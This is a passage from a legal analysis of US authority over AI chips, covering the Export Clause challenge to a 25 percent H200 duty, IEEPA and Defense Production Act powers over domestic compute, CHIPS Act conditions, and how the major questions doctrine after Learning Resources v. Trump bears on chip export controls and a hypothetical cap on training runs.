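In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court applied this test to a per-barrel charge on exported crude oil that funded oil spill cleanup. The court treated the charge as a tax because it depended on how much oil the company exported, not on services the company received.

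The chip duty would almost certainly fail as a user fee. The duty on 10,000 H200s worth $300 million is $75 million, which is more than it costs customs officials to clear them. A private laboratory, not the government, does the testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration does not appear to have called the charge a user fee.

So the government has to show that the duty is not on exports. Its best argument begins with the fact that customs collects the duty when a chip enters the country, before its export has begun. In *Kosydar v. National Cash Register* (1974), the Supreme Court let Ohio tax cash registers that a company had built for foreign buyers, because they were still in its warehouse. That case concerned the clause on state taxes, but it shows that intending to export a product does not by itself make it an export.

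Ordinary tariffs also support the government's position. A steel tariff raises the cost of American cars sold abroad, but it is not generally considered a violation of the Export Clause. Congress often provides by statute for refunds of import duties on re-exported goods, but a duty without a refund would not normally be unconstitutional.

Steel tariffs, however, apply whether or not the steel leaves the country. The Court has distinguished general taxes from taxes that the government imposes on goods "because of their intended exportation", and the chip duty looks much more like the second kind. The duty is zero on an H200 bound for a large data center in Texas and 25 percent on an identical one bound for Shanghai. Ohio taxed the cash registers as it taxed other property, but whether a company owes the chip duty depends largely on the destination. BIS also requires the chips to stop in the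 United States as a condition of the sale, so the duty, like the old stamp taxes, burdens a step that the exporter can't skip.

Customs records could strengthen either side's case. The government can plausibly call the duty an import tariff with exemptions if companies like the hypothetical bank have paid a sizable share of it, but that label would be hard to defend if nearly all the money came from chips that went to China.

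The Export Clause claim is weaker for the H20 deal because those chips could go directly from Taiwan to China, and the government could argue that Nvidia never exported them "from any State". Dong acknowledges that some cases support this argument and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Bringing the H200 through the United States gave the administration a tariff statute to rely on but exposed it to a stronger Export Clause claim.

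Dong calls the arrangement illegal because of the fee ban and Congress's power to tax, but writes only that it "may" violate the Export Clause. The Congressional Research Service also considers the Export Clause question uncertain. In a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on November 12, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on Congress's two tax committees, described the arrangement as "what appears to be an unconstitutional export tax system". They were opening an investigation and asked Commerce to preserve its records, including any on the Section 232 investigation.

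The H200 duty seems more likely than not to be an export tax in substance. The main reason for doubt is that the Court's cases concern charges on goods leaving the country, and none involved goods that the government had first required someone to import.

### What the duty has raised

For months there was little to tax. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China, according to *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). In July, another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Nvidia recorded its first H200 shipments to China in the quarter that ended on July 26,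 and they made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data center revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (The Next Web, 2026).

Sales then rose sharply before stopping. Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had been restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

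If all $2.4 billion came from H200s on which the duty was paid, and their customs value matched their sale price, the government would have received about $600 million from that quarter's sales. The earlier quarter would add at most about $220 million. Both amounts are estimates based on Nvidia's sales, not customs receipts.

The true amount could be well above that. AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, several times what Nvidia said it had sold. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of them as sales, or the report may be wrong. But the duty is due when a chip enters the United States, not when a Chinese customer accepts it, so the 25 percent would already have been due on any of those chips that took the required route and cleared customs for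 consumption.

The rate appears not to have changed. In November, Wyden and Neal still described a 25 percent charge on chips passing through the United States, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping left the proclamation in place. If Nvidia resumes H200 sales to China on the same terms, it will owe the duty again. It would have little reason to challenge the duty in court, since it could lose the licenses if it won.

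## Emergency, defense production and funding powers inside the United States

ECRA gives BIS little power over chips that stay in the United States, so a President would need another statute to regulate an Ohio hospital that buys H100s or a Texas developer that trains a model on its own chips. The most likely options are IEEPA, which covers dealings with foreign interests in an emergency, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct industrial production for national defense. The government can also attach conditions to the money it gives chipmakers.

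### Foreign interests under IEEPA

To use IEEPA, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. According to the *Harvard Law Review* note *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, Presidents before the 2010s generally used the statute in foreign crises that had little to do with economics. Carter, for example, froze Iranian government assets to win the release of American hostages. The declaration is not much of an obstacle, because courts are reluctant to second-guess a President's finding that an emergency exists. An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and since *Chadha*, Congress can end one early only by a resolution that the President can veto.

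The requirement of a foreign interest is harder to get around. IEEPA lets the President block or regulate the holding, use and transfer of property only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it. If a company in Shenzhen rents H100s in Virginia, the rental contract gives it an interest, so the President could probably forbid the deal even though BIS's remote access rule apparently does not cover it. The Ohio hospital's case is different because TSMC, which made its chips in Taiwan, has no claim on them once the hospital has paid for them.

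The government could argue that "any interest" covers the stakes of foreign investors in an American cloud company. Courts have read the phrase broadly in sanctions cases, and have let the Treasury freeze an American charity's funds because a foreign terrorist group stood to benefit from them. But shareholders do not ordinarily own a company's equipment, and nearly every large public company has some foreign shareholders, so under the government's reading Congress's limit would exclude almost nothing.

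IEEPA can reach sales between people in the United States when there is a real foreign interest. In June 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on the statute to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. It could plausibly use the same rules against Huawei's AI chips in an American data center. The Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but that ruling does not affect this more traditional use of the statute.

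IEEPA also denies the President power to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials. The exception covers films, publications and similar works in any format, and two federal courts relied on it in 2020 to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. Chips are not informational materials, but the text and images that a model produces for a foreign customer might be, so a cloud company could argue that cutting off the customer indirectly blocks those materials. The government would answer that it is regulating the rental of machines. That answer seems stronger for a customer training a secret model than for one using a chatbot to write articles, but no court has decided how the exception applies to AI training.

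### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department made the main attempt to use IEEPA on American data centers in January 2024, when it proposed a rule for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule would have required these companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records on them, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce left the technical test for such models to later notices. The rule would also have let Commerce restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign countries or customers.

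The rule relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. It would have affected an American start-up only slightly, because the start-up's cloud company would have had to establish that the start-up was not foreign, but nobody would have had to report its training runs. The Shenzhen company renting in Virginia would have had to identify itself, and Commerce might have learned what it was training.

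Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since. President Biden had ordered the training reports in Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an order that Trump signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. Commerce could revive the checks fairly easily, but they would still apply to foreign customers and not to Americans training their own models.

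### Priority orders and allocation

The DPA does not require a foreign interest. Its definition of "national defense", quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". Congress has repeatedly expanded the definition since the Korean War.

Title I contains the Act's powers of compulsion. One lets the President require companies to fill government orders before other orders. Regulations divide these priority orders into two grades, DO and DX, and DX orders come first. Suppose an American cloud company has rented out all of its 20,000 H100s, and the Army places a priority order for 5,000 of them. The company must serve the Army first and move other customers off those chips. Another section of the Act protects the company from paying damages if those customers sue for breach of contract. But the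 Army is only buying computing time, and its order doesn't let it control who uses the other 15,000 chips or what those users train.

The other Title I power lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey of federal powers, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, describes how an administration might turn allocation into a partial licensing system. Officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet the Bureau of Industry and Security's safety requirements, or order companies that do not meet them to put other work first. The survey calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and considers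 it unlikely.

There are few precedents for using the allocation power. The Institute for Law & AI writes that no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War, but *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it during the pandemic to direct medical supplies to domestic production. The institute's claim seems too strong, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency cited the allocation power when it restricted exports of masks and gloves in April 2020. Restricting those exports during a shortage is still very different from deciding which companies may train AI models.

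Title I also bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. The statute requires these findings only for controls on civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition on Title I generally. An Army order for 5,000 chips would not need them, but a plan to ration H100s among private developers almost certainly would. The President would then have to show a shortage, and evidence that the models are dangerous would not be enough.

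The President can no longer use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to seize chips. Title II of the act contained the requisition power, which Truman's lawyers called too cumbersome in *Youngstown*, and Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let that title expire in 1953.

### Paying for production

Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the President can offer companies loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. President Biden used it in March 2023 to support American manufacturing of printed circuit boards and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. Before the government buys or subsidizes production, the President must generally determine that the product is essential to national defense and that Title III is the most cost-effective and expedient way to meet the need.

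The government can attach conditions to this money, including ones that help it track chips, but a company can avoid them by turning the money down. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funds for fiscal year 2027, so Title III could give the government much more influence over manufacturers. The government would still have little influence through Title III over an AI developer that buys its chips with private money.

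### Reports on large training runs

Section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, is the power that came closest to covering domestic AI training. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defense, and last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

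In October 2023, Biden used the DPA in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 to require ongoing reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies affected. Companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set different criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

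Biden also ordered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model. The requirement covered clusters at a single site, with fast connections between the machines and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 101,000 H100 chips, based on the chip's 16-bit speed for dense data. A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

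Commerce had begun collecting information from companies by late January 2024, and in September BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Members of the House Oversight Committee disagreed over whether Biden had abused the Defense Production Act (The Washington Times, 2024). Critics argued that the Act "is about production", not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency.

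Neither objection is very persuasive against a reporting requirement, and the Institute for Law & AI calls both legally dubious. Section 705 does not require the President to declare an emergency, and a company that has filed its report may continue training its models. The section also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The government could argue that it cannot judge this for AI without knowing who has the chips, whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the models, and whether the models are reliable enough for soldiers to use.

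A better objection is that Biden turned an occasional survey into permanent supervision. BIS's earlier surveys described an industry at one moment, but Biden's order had no end date. President George H. W. Bush warned in 1992 that even peacetime surveys of industry could "intrude inappropriately" on business owners. Ball and Frazier (2026) add in *Kicking the Tires* that Congress meant Title VII mainly to help officials administer the rest of the Act. On that view, reports on chips and security fit section 705 fairly well because they bear on what industry can supply. Results showing that a model gives dangerous biology advice fit less well, though the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

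The courts never settled the dispute. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS finalized its proposed regulation. Section 705 did not change, so a later President could ask for similar reports while the section remains in force.

### The threat against Anthropic

A year later, the Trump administration threatened Anthropic, an AI company, with a much stronger DPA power than the one Biden had used. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials gave the company until that Friday to accept the military's terms. If it refused, officials might declare it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to get the software anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use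 of AI by Military* (2026).

Rozenshtein thinks that Hegseth probably had Title I of the DPA in mind and that its reach depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude would more clearly be an order for something new. DPA regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

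By the same reasoning, the government has a stronger claim to computing time than to a retrained model, because a cloud company that already rents out H100s cannot easily argue that the Army is asking for a new product. The priority power does not obviously cover an instruction to stop training a model, because such an instruction is not an order for goods or services.

The administration never tested its theory. By the Friday deadline it had apparently dropped the DPA threat, Lawfare reported, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. A federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling concerned a different power, so it does not establish what Title I allows.

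In the spring, the administration also considered having the government review advanced models before their release. Ball and Frazier argued in May that no part of the Defense Production Act clearly authorized officials to require such reviews, and recommended voluntary testing.

### Whether the Act is in force

The DPA is in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers will end on December 11 unless Congress acts again. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it, first to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. H.R. 6500, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to December 11, and the President signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

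The government was still using its Defense Production Act powers in the fall. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported in October that Trump had formally declared shortfalls in energy production a risk to national defense.

During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, though the law firm Haynes Boone says they can arguably still place rated orders under some contracts they have already awarded. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that do not expire, including those on voluntary industry agreements and reviews of foreign investment. Section 705 is not on the list, so a President who wanted new reports on training runs would have to wait for Congress to renew it.

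A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the President use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The condition might restrain a President less than it seems to, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

### Grants and government shareholdings

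The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. A company that accepts an award signs an agreement with Commerce and takes on duties that other companies do not have. For ten years, it generally may not make major expansions of its chipmaking capacity in China or another country of concern. If it does, Commerce can demand the money back. The company also may not enter certain joint research or technology licensing arrangements with foreign entities of concern.

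Because these duties come from contracts, they bind only the companies that sign. TSMC accepted an award for its factories in Arizona, but a cloud company that buys chips made there has no obligations to Commerce under that agreement. Commerce could try to write tracking requirements into future awards, but it would have to persuade manufacturers to accept them and show that the statute allows them. To add them to existing awards, it would usually need the company's consent.

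The Trump administration got such consent from Intel in August 2025. Intel had not yet received $5.7 billion of its CHIPS Act award, and the government had promised it another $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about a tenth of the company, in exchange for the combined $8.9 billion. The government did not take a board seat.

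Critics point out that the CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but doesn't mention buying shares. Congress could have explicitly allowed the government to invest in companies, as it did in 2018 for the government's international development bank. Critics also doubt that Intel was free to refuse, because two weeks earlier Trump had called for its chief executive to resign.

The government can answer that the Act lets Commerce enter into "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate, that Intel's board approved the deal, and that taxpayers should share in any gains. The first argument is the strongest. But Congress wrote that provision to help Commerce run a financial assistance program, and a challenger could fairly argue that becoming a major shareholder is not part of running one.

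The administration has also bought stakes in companies under the DPA. In July 2025, for example, the Defense Department used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. H.R. 7688 would limit such investments.

Owning shares gives the government little control over how anyone uses chips. The government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board on most matters, and even a controlling shareholder could not tell Intel's customers what to compute. According to Intel, the deal also ended the government's rights to reclaim $2.2 billion it had already paid the company or to share in profits tied to that money, so Commerce gave up some contractual power in exchange for stock.

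### Whether any agency can license training at home

| Power | Trigger | Reach over domestic chips | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Chips that foreigners own, rent or supply | Needs a foreign interest; exempts informational materials |
| DPA Title I, priority orders | National defense need | Companies able to supply chips or compute | Gives the government first place in line, not control over other uses |
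| DPA Title I, allocation | National defense need, plus findings of scarcity to control the civilian market | Potentially any scarce chips | Few precedents; aimed at shortages |
| DPA Title III | Determination that industry cannot meet a defense need | Companies that accept funding | Companies can decline |
| DPA Title VII, section 705 | Information needed to administer the Act | Any chip owner or AI developer | Information only |
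| CHIPS Act awards | Signed agreement | Recipients, mainly manufacturers | Does not bind their customers |

Several writers conclude that no existing statute lets an agency license domestic training runs in general. The Institute for Law & AI surveyed even unlikely sources of power, such as the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law, and concluded that they could not support full oversight of AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models. The Center for American Progress is more optimistic about existing powers, including the DPA and IEEPA, but argues only that the White House could "potentially" use them to address AI's challenges, which is consistent with there being no general licensing power.

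The best opposing argument relies on the power to allocate. The President could find that advanced chips are scarce and essential to defense, then allocate them only to developers that pass BIS's safety tests. Because Congress mentioned "facilities" and "services" as well as materials, he could try to apply the order to data centers already operating. During a severe wartime shortage, a court might well uphold a temporary order that reserved chips for military work and let civilians share the rest.

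A permanent licensing system would be much harder to defend. The President would have to keep finding that chips were scarce, and the legal basis would disappear if they became plentiful, even if the models trained on them had become more dangerous. Judges would also question whether a statute about defense supplies grants such a large power over a new industry, because the Supreme Court now expects clearer language from Congress for powers of that size.

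The claim therefore seems right for general licensing, but the government still has some power over domestic compute. It can take priority for its own work, demand information while section 705 is in force, and block some foreign customers. A Texas developer that trains a model for American users on its own H100s, without federal money or foreign partners, needs no license under any of these statutes, even if the run exceeds 10^26 operations.

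## When courts demand clearer authority from Congress

To cap AI training under the DPA, a President would have to rely on a general power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". BIS's rule on foreign data centers likewise depends on how much the word "transfer" covers. If a company challenged either measure, judges could limit the broad language through their own reading of the statute, the major questions doctrine or the nondelegation doctrine.

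### How judges limit a broad statute

From 1984 to 2024, under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered, as long as the interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Commerce Department had required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, under a statute that allowed observers but left unclear who had to pay. The Court told judges to work out the best reading of a statute themselves. They may give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently since the statute passed, and Congress can still leave a decision to the agency.

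BIS therefore can't count on winning a dispute over the meaning of "transfer" just by showing that its reading is reasonable. But *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from that act's rules on judicial review.

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political significance, even if a statute could be read to grant it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a nationwide shift away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that the power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the administration cancel $430 billion in loans.

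An agency action's size may not be enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the doctrine as applying at least, or perhaps especially, when an agency extends its reach in a new direction. That uncertainty matters for chip exports because the controls are enormous but licensing is an old practice.

The nondelegation doctrine limits Congress rather than the executive. Even a clear statute is void if it hands over Congress's lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. The test is lenient, and since 1935 the Court has not struck down a statute for giving the executive too much discretion. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a law under which the Federal Communications Commission collects money from phone companies to subsidize service, but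 it repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an action will affect the whole economy.

Congress has more freedom to delegate in foreign affairs. *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) involved a company accused of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, which was fighting Paraguay. Congress had let the President ban arms sales to the two countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress must often give the President more discretion abroad than it could at home. This precedent is very useful to a government defending chip controls. But as Justice Gorsuch pointed out in 2026, that law covered one class of goods and two countries, whereas ECRA covers most commercial goods and the whole world.

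### The tariff case

In early 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Small businesses and 12 states sued. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that this power does not include imposing tariffs.

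Chief Justice Roberts wrote for all six Justices in the majority on the statute's text. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, which includes tariffs, and the government conceded that the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own. IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties. Many statutes let agencies "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate stock trading but cannot tax it.

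Roberts added that IEEPA covers "exportation" as well as "importation". If the power to regulate included the power to tax, the statute would authorize export taxes, which the Constitution forbids. By the same reasoning, a President could not use IEEPA to charge Nvidia a share of its sales to China.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine (Parts II-A-2 and III). There he reasoned that Congress would not have handed over so much of its taxing power in vague words, and noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years. The stakes were also far larger than in earlier cases. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and trade deals that could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, or to exempt tariffs because of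 their effect on foreign affairs, but he left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers.

Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the government lost even without the major questions doctrine. Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in the key provision of IEEPA, which combine into 99 possible powers. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so a power to impose tariffs would be the only one that does. She had dissented in earlier major questions cases because she thought the Court was overriding broad powers that Congress had granted. Jackson also relied on committee reports, which described the provision as a power to freeze and control foreign property.

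Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs, like quotas and embargoes, are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, which the government later defended under the same words in IEEPA's predecessor. A court upheld the tariff in 1975, and two years later Congress used those words again in IEEPA. Kavanaugh thought this history made the authorization clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, and that the Court had never applied it there before.

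| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine in domestic cases | Major questions doctrine in foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Accept it | Apply it to tariffs; less clear for other powers |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Reject it | Reject it |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Accept it | Reject it |

Six Justices therefore accept the doctrine for domestic policy, but Kavanaugh pointed out that at most three would apply it to foreign affairs. He concluded that its role there is still an open question.

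The three who applied it also disagree about how it works. Barrett sees it as ordinary reading in context. In an earlier case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Most people would not take this to cover two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. Gorsuch replied that the trip seems wrong only because the babysitter is acting for someone else, and that people using someone else's authority need clear permission for anything extraordinary. He treats the doctrine as a constitutional rule that protects Congress. Barrett would accept less obvious clues that Congress meant to grant a power, so BIS's long practice of licensing exports would probably help it more with her than with Gorsuch.

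### Whether foreign affairs should be an exception

Supporters of an exception argue that judges are badly placed to second-guess the President on national security. Roberts himself disclaimed any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". A judge can't easily tell how many H100s would make a difference to a Chinese weapons program, and some of the evidence may be secret. Kavanaugh added that Congress writes foreign affairs statutes broadly on purpose, because it can't foresee every threat. If a President goes too far, Congress can amend the law or withhold money.

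Kavanaugh gave two examples of what the doctrine might have prevented. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court accepted that a law authorizing force after the September 11 attacks also let the military detain an American who had fought with the Taliban, though the law did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of a deal to free hostages, though no statute specifically authorized this. Gorsuch answered that the President had some constitutional power of his own in both cases, whereas nobody thought he had any over peacetime tariffs.

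Opponents fear that a foreign affairs exception would extend to much of domestic policy. Gorsuch asked whether it would have covered the Court's cases on climate change and COVID-19, since both problems are global. The *Harvard Law Review* note *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* argues that recent administrations have presented the same measures to the public as industrial policy and to the courts as foreign affairs. Its examples include President Trump's 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminum from every country, which he justified by insufficient production at home, and President Biden's decision to block a Japanese company's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel. If a court mistakenly allowed a President a power, it would also be hard for Congress to take it back, because the President could veto the bill.

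The argument about competence is strong when applied to questions of fact but much weaker when applied to the meaning of words. A court could accept BIS's judgment about what a Chinese developer can do with 800 H100s and still decide for itself whether renting them out is a "transfer".

Gorsuch's alternative test, whether the President has independent power over the subject, would also be hard to apply to chips. Kavanaugh called it "jurisprudentially chaotic" because nobody agrees on where the President's own powers end. The President has a plausible claim to some independent authority over military technology, but the same H100 can help design a missile or recommend products to online shoppers.

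### A license requirement for chip exports

*Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that challengers can now raise the major questions doctrine against export restrictions. They can, but they would be relying on reasoning that only three Justices joined.

Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, uses Gorsuch's approach to make a fuller case against the chip controls. The President has no power of his own to stop a private company from selling civilian goods abroad, so the controls depend entirely on what Congress granted. Del Terzo describes the controls that began in October 2022 as unprecedented in scope, affecting hundreds of billions of dollars in commerce. ECRA also lets the executive restrict exports for foreign policy reasons, which Del Terzo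 considers open-ended enough to resemble the power the government claimed under IEEPA.

The economic stakes therefore favor a challenger, but the statutory text strongly favors the government. In the tariff case, the President claimed a power that Congress had not mentioned, whereas in ECRA Congress expressly told the executive to control exports and require licenses for them. Del Terzo acknowledges that Congress did part of what was needed in 2018, when it replaced emergency controls under IEEPA with a more specific statute.

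Past practice also helps the government. In his *Learning Resources* dissent, Thomas listed early laws that gave the President wide control over trade. A 1794 act let him keep all ships in American ports when he thought public safety required it, and a 1795 act let him permit arms exports that Congress had otherwise banned. BIS can also point to its long record of licensing goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls are also clearly foreign in character, since the chips are going to foreign buyers, and the President may have some independent authority over chips with military uses.

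Together, these factors clearly favor upholding an ordinary license requirement. Del Terzo's comparison with the tariffs seems strained, because using a power that Congress named, even on a very large scale, is different from using one that Congress never mentioned. The Diffusion Rule would have been a harder case because its numerical caps were both new and enormous.

A nondelegation challenge would probably fail. Congress told officials which dangers to consider and which purposes to serve, and that should satisfy the lenient test even without the extra freedom that *Curtiss-Wright* allows. Thomas would go further and not apply the doctrine when Congress delegates its power over foreign trade.

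### The November 2026 data center control

When BIS requires a license to ship new chips to a foreign data center that will serve Chinese companies, it is still licensing an export or reexport, so the analysis is much the same. The government's position is weaker for chips already in a Malaysian data center. BIS has to treat a new customer or a new use of those chips as an "in-country transfer", and Congress did not mention renting out computing power when it defined that term.

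BIS's earlier advice also weakens its position, because from 2009 onward it told companies that some cloud services were not exports. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had repeatedly said it lacked the power to do so. BIS's advice was narrower than the FDA's statements, but BIS would still have difficulty claiming that it has always read "transfer" this way.

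The other factors favor the government. The rule applies only to large amounts of computing power supplied to companies from a few countries, so its economic effects are much smaller than those of a tariff on nearly all imports. The chips are abroad, and most affected customers are foreign. BIS also has experience judging how foreign buyers might misuse American technology. In several major questions cases, by contrast, an agency had moved outside its usual field, as when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to stop landlords from evicting tenants.

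The major questions doctrine therefore probably wouldn't decide a challenge to this rule. The more serious risk for BIS is that a court reads the statute in the ordinary way and finds that it doesn't authorize the rule. Kagan's opinion shows that the executive can lose a foreign affairs case without any special rule against it, because a word doesn't have the meaning the government needs. That risk is greatest for chips already abroad, where the text and past practice leave the outcome uncertain.

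### A domestic cap on training runs

Suppose the President found that advanced chips were scarce and essential to national defense, and then used the Defense Production Act's allocation power to bar anyone in the United States from using more than 10^26 operations to train a model without the Commerce Department's approval.

The statute's text would give the government some support, since chips are materials and data centers are facilities. But allocating something usually means dividing it among the people who want it. Under the cap, a company that reached 10^26 operations on its own chips would have to stop even if nobody else needed the chips, so the order would look more like a safety rule than a way to divide a scarce supply.

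Past practice also suggests that courts would demand clearer authority from Congress. The officials who allocated aluminum during the Korean War were not trying to prevent a dangerous use of it. The closest comparisons are cases the government lost, such as *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). In that case, the workplace safety agency had used a general power over "safe and healthful working conditions" to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.

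The economic stakes would probably be large enough to trigger the doctrine. In the eviction case, they were nearly $50 billion. Nvidia alone earned $89 billion from data centers in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A cap would affect only part of that spending, but it would also determine which companies could build the most capable models, a choice Congress would normally expect to make itself.

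The cap's connection to foreign affairs is weak. The government could cite competition with China and the fact that most of the chips come from Taiwan, but by that reasoning almost any rule about electronics would count as foreign affairs. Kavanaugh's exception might not help either, because he stressed in defending the tariffs that they applied to imports and not to goods made in America. The cap would restrict what American companies could do with their own property at home.

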